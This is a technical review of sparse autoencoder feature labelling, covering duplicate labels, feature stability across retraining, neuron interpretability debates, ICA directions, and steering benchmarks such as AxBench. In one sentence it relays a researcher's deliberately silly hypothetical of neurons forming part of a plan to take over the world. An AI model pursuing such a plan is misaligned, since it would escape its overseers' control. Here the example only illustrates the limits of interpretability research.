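The method worked less well in Gemma. Removing 43 of 46 features raised accuracy for profession from 67.7% to 76.0%, while a simpler classifier based on 20 chosen keywords reached 90.2%. After the researchers retrained the final classification step on the biased biographies, their method reached 95.0%.

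In this experiment, the researchers needed to know only whether a feature was about gender or profession, so ten features labeled "she" would have caused no trouble. They also wrote their own interpretations from the examples and promoted tokens. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feature pages can be useful, but it provides little evidence about labels written by someone else.

Marks and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. Random features from the Pythia dictionaries averaged 52.8, features from the agreement task 62.3, and features from the biography task 81.5. The expert labels therefore probably cover features that are easier to interpret than most. Raters often mistakenly labeled a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as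 plural nouns.

### One label on many features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann analysed 722 of these expert-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. 593 of the features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features.

McCann measures how far a label identifies its feature in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose someone picks one of $N$ features at random and tells a reader only its label. Before seeing the label, the reader has $N$ equally likely candidates, which is $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, then $\log_2 n_a$ bits remain after the reader sees it. The average over all features is

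$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

and the information in the labels is the difference:

$$I(F; A) = \log_2 N - H(F \mid A)$$

For example, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which of four equally likely features is meant. If three have the label "plural nouns" and one has the label "she", knowing the label leaves an average of ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. The labels therefore supply about 0.81 bits, whereas four different labels would supply all 2.

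Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, and leave 2.85, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 7 equally likely features. Most features are not close to this average. The label "plural nouns" is shared by 101 features, while 129 features have a label of their own.

### How much depends on the grammar features

The expert labels come largely from experiments on grammar, which affects the result. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular or plural forms. These 13 cover 307 features, or 43% of the total, and account for about 2.14 of the remaining 2.85 bits. For the other 415 features, the labels leave only about 1.24 bits, or between two and three candidates. Of these features, 69% still share a label, so shared labels are common outside grammar too, but the groups are usually much smaller.

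The sample also combines two models and many places within them. McCann's abstract says the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but the paper's table shows 18 combinations of layer and component. A Neuronpedia user would know the model and dictionary from the page's address, which would narrow the 101 candidates to an average of five or six per place. Of the 106 labels that appear more than once, 60 span at least two layers. Some of these could describe a single concept that the model passes from layer to layer, as McCann acknowledges. Ten features labeled "she" are harder to explain this way because they all come from the same place.

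The paper's totals don't add up either. It reports 470 labelled features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which would leave 746 features instead of the stated total of 722. The missing 24 hardly affect the main result. If all 24 had unique labels, the share of features with a shared label would fall only from 82.1% to 79.5%.

A bigger problem is that McCann counts labels as the same only if their wording is identical. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different, so the true overlap could be greater. But the count also leaves out the notes that the experts wrote on 70 features. Some of these notes distinguish between features labeled "plural nouns". For example, the experts noted that one fires in algebra and another in several languages. Part of the overlap therefore came from keeping only the short label.

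McCann expects duplicates to be at least as common among machine-written labels, but did not measure this. A count of exact matches might show fewer duplicates, because a language model can describe two similar features in slightly different words. Newer methods that ask for very short labels, such as "cities", could produce more exact matches. A fair comparison would have to group labels by meaning.

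Neuronpedia may not display the expert labels at all. It hosts a set of Pythia-70M dictionaries that appears to be the one Marks and colleagues trained. One feature page from this set has a label written by GPT-4o mini, "words related to data structures or programming functions", and no score. The experts may not have labelled this feature, so this page alone can't show whether Neuronpedia imported their labels.

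### A score for telling similar features apart

A detection test usually can't reveal a collision. McCann proves a simple version of this, showing that two features get the same score if they have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts. The label may not be the problem in that extreme case, because no description of when the features fire could distinguish them. Features that fire on overlapping but different texts are a more useful case, but a test with random non-activating texts would seldom separate them.

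McCann proposes a discrimination score to test a label against its feature's closest neighbours:

1. Record which texts in a large sample activate each feature.
2. For feature $f$, find the $k$ features with the most similar activations. Similarity is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either.
3. For each neighbour $g$, choose pairs of texts. The first text, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the second, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
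4. Give a judge model the label of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
5. Count how often the judge rates $t^+$ higher, and average over the neighbours:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the probability that the judge gives. Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ fires on plural nouns in legal texts. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so the judge should be right about half the time, for a score near 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should nearly always choose correctly. The formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that gave both texts the same probability would score 0. Counting a tie as half a correct choice would fix this.

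McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. But changing one label to "nouns in the plural" would restore that label's full score without making it more specific. The correction also penalises a label that accurately describes the same concept at several layers.

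The discrimination score is a better test of the label itself, and it may be cheaper than McCann suggests. McCann estimates that, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score, but this appears to count a detection score as a single comparison. The 32 pairs require 64 judgements, while Paulo and colleagues based their detection costs on 100 texts per feature. The judging could therefore cost less than ordinary detection, although someone would first have to find each feature's neighbours. McCann's paper proposes both scores but reports no results for either.

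## Whether features recur when a dictionary is retrained

A label can distinguish a feature from its neighbours only within the same dictionary. Researchers keep training new dictionaries for the same models, with different widths, training text or random seeds. If the same features recur, people can reuse the old labels. Otherwise, someone has to label the new dictionary from scratch, and it becomes less clear what the old labels described.

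### Matching two dictionaries

Index numbers usually can't help with this, because training puts features in an arbitrary order. Researchers compare directions instead, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

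Looking up the nearest new feature for each old one isn't enough, because several old features can have the same nearest neighbour. The usual remedy is a one-to-one assignment, which gives each old feature its own partner and makes the sum of the cosines as high as possible. Take two old features, A and B, and two new ones:

| | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

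A and feature 1 are the best single match, but pairing them leaves B with feature 2, for a total of 1.00. Pairing A with feature 2 and B with feature 1 gives 1.65. The Hungarian method finds the pairing with the highest total without trying them all, which matters when each dictionary has 16,000 features.

The assignment gives every feature a partner, even features with no real equivalent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) therefore run the assignment twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and report two figures. The first, counterpart agreement, is the share of features for which both runs choose the same partner. The second is the share of features that also have a cosine above 0.7 (an angle below about 46 degrees) in both runs, and only these count as shared.

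### Different seeds

The seed determines the random values from which training starts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds and got substantially different features, according to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues. This fits Barez and colleagues' estimate that often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

The rest may fail to recur because there is more than one good dictionary, rather than because they are noise. Suppose the activations at one place in a model fall evenly around a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct all of them, with at most two active at a time. Turning all three by 60 degrees leaves the training loss unchanged, because the activations are spread evenly. Yet each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old ones, a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries share no features, and more data wouldn't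 settle which of them is right.

Ghosh and colleagues make the point formally. They measure how far apart two sets of decoder directions are after the best reordering:

$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_{P} \left\lVert \bar{D}(\theta) - \bar{D}(\theta')\,P \right\rVert_F$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two trained SAEs, the columns of $\bar{D}$ are their directions scaled to length 1, and $P$ reorders the columns. They prove that the distance between an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it shrinks toward zero as the data grows. The proof requires that both runs have the same objective, that the loss on the sample approaches the true average loss, that training gets close to the best solution, and that there is only one best set of features, apart from their order. The circle violates the last condition. The theorem assumes that real activations meet that condition,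 which is the point in dispute.

Ghosh and colleagues cite two other results that suggest the circle fairly represents what goes wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change with the seed carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. In the toy case, retraining would recover the plane of the circle every time, but not the same three directions. A label for the whole plane could then stay valid after labels for single features no longer apply, but Neuronpedia's feature pages describe single directions.

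### Different widths

When two dictionaries differ in width, their features cannot all be matched one-to-one, whatever seeds are used in training. A dictionary with 65,536 features has four times as many as one with 16,384, so a one-to-one assignment must leave three quarters of the larger dictionary's features unmatched.

Some features go unmatched because of feature splitting. Suppose the small dictionary has a "bank" feature with direction (1, 0), and the large dictionary has "river bank" at (0.8, 0.6) and "investment bank" at (0.8, −0.6). Both new features have a cosine of 0.8 with the old one, but only one can be matched to it. If a researcher copied the label "bank" to the matched feature, the label would be accurate but too broad. If the new directions were instead (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both cosines would be 0.6, below the 0.7 threshold. "Bank" would then count as lost, even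 though the large dictionary covers both senses of the word. A low match rate between dictionaries of different widths can therefore overstate how much earlier work has been lost.

Absorption can mislead in the opposite direction. Let (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for whatever else the model represents about the word "short", which then has activations (1, 1). One dictionary fires both features on "short". In the other, the decoder vector of the "short" feature points along (1, 1), so this feature reconstructs the word by itself, and the encoder vector of the S feature points along (1, −1), which gives zero on "short". Comparing the two dictionaries gives these cosines:

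| Feature | Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "Short" | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Every value exceeds 0.7, so both features count as shared. Yet the label "words that start with S" correctly describes the response to "short" in only one of the two dictionaries. A threshold of 0.7 is strict compared with chance, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a label written for one feature also fits its match.

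### How much training data a stable feature takes

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether SAEs need the hundreds of millions of tokens that people normally train them on. They trained four types of SAE on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For two of the types on Gemma 2 2B, the features matched the reference as follows:

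| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Counterpart agreement | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Decoder vectors in the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens have an average cosine of 0.454 with their partners in the reference. If all the directions were random, the best of 16,000 candidates in a space of about 2,000 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.1. But two features can be this similar and still need different labels, as three matched pairs from a ReLU dictionary illustrate. In the closest pair, with a cosine between 0.8 and 1, both features fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs such as those before "than". In the middle pair,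 between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data feature was about medical topics and its partner about mathematical expressions, code and lists. In the loosest pair, one feature responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. One pair per level can't show how often such mismatches happen, but the middle pair is about as well aligned as the average BatchTopK match.

The usual quality measures hardly reflect any of this. For one ReLU dictionary with 16,000 features, the automated interpretability score was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. Reconstruction was also nearly the same, and in most settings a classifier limited to one feature did about as well with the SAEs trained on less data. Absorption didn't improve reliably with more data either, so it isn't just a result of stopping training too early.

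The choice of data also affected the interpretability scores. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were far apart from each other, instead of a random sample, the scores rose in 79% of the comparisons but reconstruction got worse. The selected activations were unusual, with an average length 29% above normal at the smallest budget. Someone building a dictionary could therefore raise the average score of its labels while making it worse at reconstructing the model's activations.

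The two runs probably shared a random seed, and the match rates would likely be lower with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. The reference is also only one run. Even two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens wouldn't match perfectly, so it is hard to say how far 29% is below the highest rate one could expect.

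Training length may also matter. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but 5 million activations, each used once in batches of 2,048, provide only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If the small runs were that short, some features may be missing because of too few updates as well as too little data.

### When an unstable dictionary is still useful

An SAE can be useful even if its features aren't the only correct set. Ghosh and colleagues recommend small budgets for people who care about reconstruction or overall performance, and explicit reproducibility checks for people who study individual features.

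Many uses of Neuronpedia don't depend on whether a feature would recur if the dictionary were retrained with another seed. A released dictionary's weights don't change, so a researcher who finds a helpful feature can send a colleague the link, and the colleague will see the same feature. Recurrence does matter if they claim that the model itself has this concept as a unit, or conclude from a missing feature that the model lacks a concept. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some dictionaries trained from other seeds, so users of those dictionaries can look for the feature in the other versions before making such a claim.

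Carrying labels to a new dictionary is harder. *SAEVerbalizer* avoids matching features between dictionaries by training a model to write labels from feature directions, which could then be applied to a second dictionary. Other researchers have proposed doing without trained dictionaries or without stored labels.

### Labelling neurons instead

Retraining a dictionary doesn't change the model's neurons, so a neuron's label can last as long as the model does. Neuronpedia's upload of 8.6 million neurons would be a more durable basis for labels than any SAE if neurons had meanings that fit in a label, but most researchers had stopped expecting them to. The median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric.

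In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. The model's last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons, but he finds 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

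In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Neurons in models of this kind can be strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others, and the audit counts each sign as a separate pole. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one job on each pole, and most of those would need two labels.

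People quickly compared the 90% with Cammarata's 2023 figure of 1.7%. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the essay but pointed out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 figure covers GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and counts whole neurons. It also comes from a project that scored GPT-4's labels by how well they predicted activations. The new audit counts how many jobs a pole has, which is an easier standard because a neuron can have one job that a short label describes badly.

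Cammarata estimated in the Hindustan Times that about 70% of 500 sampled GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. The 2023 figure covers the same model, so newer models can't explain the rise. Better tools and a different standard must account for it, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the standard is the main uncertainty.

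Cammarata agrees that the numbers are imprecise and wants people to read them as a rough indication, since they depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. He also notes that a tool can make a neuron look messier than it is. In many of the cases where a Titanic neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Labelling methods for SAE features that ignore the next token have the same limitation.

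According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but objected mainly that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also worries about incomplete understanding. In the Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

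The first of these objections is testable. A clever reader can nearly always find something in common among the texts that activate a neuron, so a unifying description proves little until it predicts cases the reader hadn't seen. The label "V shapes" does reasonably well on this test. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The second objection concerns combinations of neurons, so labelling a single neuron can't resolve it.

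### Tests of neuron descriptions

Goodfire published a technical companion in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They grouped each neuron's activations by which parts of the model caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the others.

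AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- **Prediction:** a judge model with only the description could tell passages that fired the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage from switching it off, as a share of what could be undone.
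- **Writing:** texts written from the description fired the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because a wrong description is unlikely to lead to record activations, though other texts may also activate the neuron. The 95% comes from a test against random text, which an overly broad description can pass. All three tests are also weighted towards strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The companion study used a different model from the audit, so it supports the essay in general but doesn't check the 90% figure.

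The companion's case for strong activations is based on sparsity. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number kept per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. Three other families showed smaller increases.

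For someone trying to read what a model is doing, the number matters more than the share. If the largest Gemma 3 model had a transcoder with 60 active features at each of its 62 layers, a reader would have about 3,700 labels to read per token, roughly one for every 77 neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transcoders would probably disturb the model's predictions more, but durable neuron labels clearly require more reading.

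inneratom-ai also found that part of the apparent tidiness in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router. Expert neurons looked selective because the router had already sorted the tokens, and sorting them with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The team hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and its own labelling test of the 90% claim was still to come at the end of November.

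In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), work done for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though the same neuron could still mean different things on different prompts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. Choi and colleagues had labelled this neuron by when it fires, and their label doesn't include the name. Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, many existing labels may describe the wrong thing by covering when neurons fire rather than what they add to the output.

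### Directions computed without an SAE

*ICA Lens*, which Neuronpedia also added in November, looks for directions that are unusual in a statistical sense. Add up many unrelated influences and the total tends to follow a bell curve, which is roughly what a random direction in activation space shows. A direction that stands for one thing is near zero on most tokens and far from zero on a few. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis, which for a score $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is

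$$\mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3$$

A bell curve with variance 1 has an excess kurtosis of 0. A score that is 0 on 99% of tokens, 10 on 0.5% and −10 on the remaining 0.5% has the same variance but an excess kurtosis of 97. Independent component analysis adjusts the activations so that every direction has the same variance, then searches for a set of directions whose scores are as far from a bell curve as possible.

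In theory, independent component analysis could recover a unique set of sources, apart from their order, scale and sign. This requires activations to be mixtures of independent sources, with at most one normally distributed and no more sources than dimensions. Superposition would violate the last requirement, since it means having more concepts than dimensions. The method also estimates its directions from a sample of text, so the components might change with another sample. Labels on components therefore need the same retraining test as labels on SAE features.

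ICA components only partly overlap with SAE features. *ICA Lens* compares each component with the closest feature in a public SAE for the same layer, and many of the matches are moderate or weak. Three of the better matches have cosines of 0.75, 0.73 and 0.68. The first is between a component for conditional repetition and a feature in GPT-2 small. When two such different methods find a similar direction, it is less likely to be an accident of either method, and the two labels can be checked against each other.

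The two kinds of direction also respond differently to the same text. On a sentence about a bank, SAE features mostly peaked on one word or a short span, while the component scores varied smoothly across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash". To test a label, the annotators write sentences that should activate the component and matched ones that should not, then revise the label if the scores don't match these expectations. This is a stricter test than using random negatives, though the annotators can only test for mistakes they think of. In benchmark tests, a small number of components worked well for classifying text and making targeted changes to a model. The project presents the components as a complement to large SAEs.

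### Descriptions on demand

A natural language autoencoder needs no stored label because it describes an activation vector on request. It has the same overall structure as an SAE, with text in place of the sparse code. One language model, the activation verbalizer, turns the vector into text, and another, the activation reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that text alone. Lin and Chanin describe the training as mostly unsupervised, so people don't have to supply correct descriptions. Comparing the recovered vector with the original shows how much information the text preserved.

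A description can contain false statements and still produce a good reconstruction. Suppose a vector mainly encodes that the text is in Korean, and the verbalizer writes "a Korean news report about a flood" when the report is about football. If the reconstructor needs only the word "Korean", the invented flood doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Lin and Chanin warn that these models confabulate, and they asked contributors for benchmarks that are hard to game.

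Retraining affects this method too. Each autoencoder works on one layer of one model, and a new version may describe the same vector in different words. Neuronpedia offers two of these autoencoders, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, a user of its API can make 120 requests an hour for up to 16 tokens each, enough for about fifteen 128-token passages an hour. More importantly, a description of one vector, unlike a catalogue entry, doesn't list other texts where the same thing occurs, and nobody can correct it for the next user.

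The verbalizer may be more useful for labelling a dictionary's features. When Lin and Chanin gave it the directions of SAE features instead of activations, it sometimes produced reasonable labels that fit the top-activating texts, though they say they don't know why this works when it does. A new dictionary could get draft labels this way without being matched to an old one. Scoring an existing label by turning it into a vector and comparing that with the feature's direction worked poorly, by their assessment.

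## Tests of steering and detection against simpler methods

A dictionary that changes with every retraining could still be worth using if its features help with practical tasks. Researchers have mostly tested features on steering, where they strengthen a feature to change what the model writes, and detection, where they use features to tell whether a text contains a concept. Both tasks have simpler alternatives. A user can ask a chat model to write about baseball, and a linear probe can learn to detect baseball from labelled examples. A study can also use a public dictionary and ignore its published labels, so good results for a dictionary don't always show that its labels are good.

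### How steering works

On Neuronpedia, a visitor can search the labels for "cats", pick a feature and choose how strongly to add it while the model writes. The tool works with chat and reasoning models and also accepts directions that don't come from a dictionary. The visitor then compares the steered text with the ordinary output. The basic operation on each token's activations is

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

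where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Some researchers clamp the feature to a fixed value instead, which adds only the difference. If the feature is already at 3, clamping it to 5 adds $2d_i$.

The toy directions from the first section show why the strength matters. Suppose the token carries an HTTP request, with activations (3, −4), and someone steers toward Korean text by adding multiples of (0.6, 0.8):

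| Strength $\alpha$ | Steered activations | Korean feature | HTTP feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −4) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | (3.6, −3.2) | 0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | (6, 0) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 20 | (15, 12) | 18.6 | 0 |

At a strength of 1, the Korean feature still doesn't fire. At 5, the token carries both concepts. At 20, the Korean direction has erased the information about the HTTP request, so later layers no longer have access to what the text was about.

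In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 with a feature that promotes the word "hair", starting from the prompt "She saw". Steering at low strength did not change the output. At moderate strength, the model produced a sentence about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and at high strength it produced "hair" repeatedly.

The right steering strength differs from feature to feature, so users normally have to try several. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the strength from the dictionary's weights. How closely other features' directions surround a feature's own partly predicted how much steering it needed, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, this measure predicted whether a feature would respond at all, but not which of the responsive features needed more strength.

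### Whether a label predicts the effect

Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but someone steering a model wants to know what happens after the feature activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an early test, treated each of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL as a claim that the neuron passes the labelled concept on to the rest of the model. Interventions on the neurons showed little or no such effect, even for the labels with the highest confidence.

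For SAE features, the closest test of published labels comes from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They took Neuronpedia's existing labels for a random sample of Gemma Scope features in Gemma 2 2B and tested each one in three steps:

1. Steer the model with the feature on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths each. This gives 12 short texts.
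2. Do the same with two other features chosen at random.
3. Show a judge model the label and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches the label.

The researchers also wrote two new kinds of label. One describes the tokens that the feature's direction promotes according to the model's weights. The other describes the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is pushed up in a real run. For features in the residual stream, the judge chose the right set this often:

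| Source of the label | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Activating texts (Neuronpedia's labels) | 49% |
| Tokens promoted by the weights | 57% |
| Tokens that change most under steering | 55% |
| Best combination | About 66% |

Assuming the judge guessed whenever it did not recognise the effect, it recognised the effect from Neuronpedia's labels for about a quarter of the features, and from the best combination for about half. The published labels contain some information about steering, but a user who picks a feature by its label should expect to be wrong often. In MLP dictionaries, the best combinations reached only 45% to 50%.

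A label based on the texts that activate a feature can be accurate and still mislead a user who steers with that feature. For example, one feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, but when active it promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Steering with it could produce talk of war instead of business. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output labels for 100 features for which both labels had passed their tests. The two were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output label either added a second aspect or described a broader concept.

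Another advantage of labels based on output is that they don't require activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead because nothing in its text sample had activated them, and built prompts from the tokens those features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP dictionaries. Many of the prompts were the start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so these features may still rarely activate on ordinary text.

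Neuronpedia's newer labelling method should help with steering for the same reason, since it also uses the tokens a feature promotes. The three-set test could check whether a label such as "cities" correctly describes a feature's effect on the model's output, which a detection score can't do.

### Reading the effect from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of the dictionary and the model to classify features, without labels or activating texts. From these weights, they computed which tokens each feature would promote. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in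 the first layers to over half in the last.

These shares depend on Liu and Deng's cutoffs, which they based on the medians of one layer in each model. To check whether the predicted effects were real, they removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active on the same token and made an equally large contribution. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer.

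A short list of words is therefore a fair description of what some features do, but others may have effects that are hard to describe in words. For example, a feature can change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to without promoting any recognisable word. Output labels based on vocabulary would also miss this effect.

### AxBench

Knowing a feature's effect doesn't establish that steering with it works better than prompting the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly. It reused the Gemma Scope dictionaries and Neuronpedia's labels, drawing 500 labels for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each label served as a concept to steer toward or detect, and the SAE method used the feature with that label. The competing methods that needed training used 144 short examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

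For steering, the model answered 10 everyday instructions per concept. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{concept}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't do well just by repeating "hair". The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that did best on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

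For detection, they reported the chance that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The table shows averages over the four layers:

| Method | What it does | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 | – |
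| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Average activations with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Bag of words | Counts the words in the text | – | 0.914 |
| SAE, by label | Uses the feature the label came from | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, by examples | Uses the feature that best separates the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. Prompting benefits from the model's training to follow instructions, but difference in means also beat the SAE without that advantage, and it takes only one subtraction to compute. With every steering method, increasing the strength made the model worse at following the instruction.

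The two SAE rows are the most relevant to labels. For detection, the researchers could usually find a much better feature in the same dictionary by using 144 examples than by relying on the label. Part of that gap may come from the data, because GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it. A method with access to examples could therefore partly learn to recognise the writer. A simple word count scored 0.914, which makes this more plausible. The test also included harder negatives, written by GPT-4o mini, that used a related word in a different sense.

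Choosing the feature from examples did nothing for steering, however. A feature that reliably recognises a concept need not produce it.

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor results to the labels, because Neuronpedia's pipeline tends to describe single tokens and miss abstract ideas. They started with the labels instead, training one direction for each of 16,000 Gemma Scope concepts. They released the results as dictionaries, and Neuronpedia now lists AxBench among its releases. These directions don't have to be interpreted after training, but the method can't find concepts that aren't already on the list.

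### Better features and better labels

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used many features that were never suited to steering. They measured this with an output score:

1. Find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and add the feature at a high strength.
3. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and multiply its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for top ranks and close to 0 for bottom ranks.
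4. Subtract the same quantity without steering.

The "hair" feature scored 0.81. A feature that fires on the word "primary" scored almost 0, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing a sentence after "primary". Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers and seldom fired on the tokens they promoted. The most obvious matches in a search of labels based on activating texts may therefore be poor choices for steering.

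The researchers then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, with Neuronpedia's labels still serving as the concepts. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results:

| Layer | SAE score in AxBench | Rerun, all features | Rerun, high output scores only | Prompting in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

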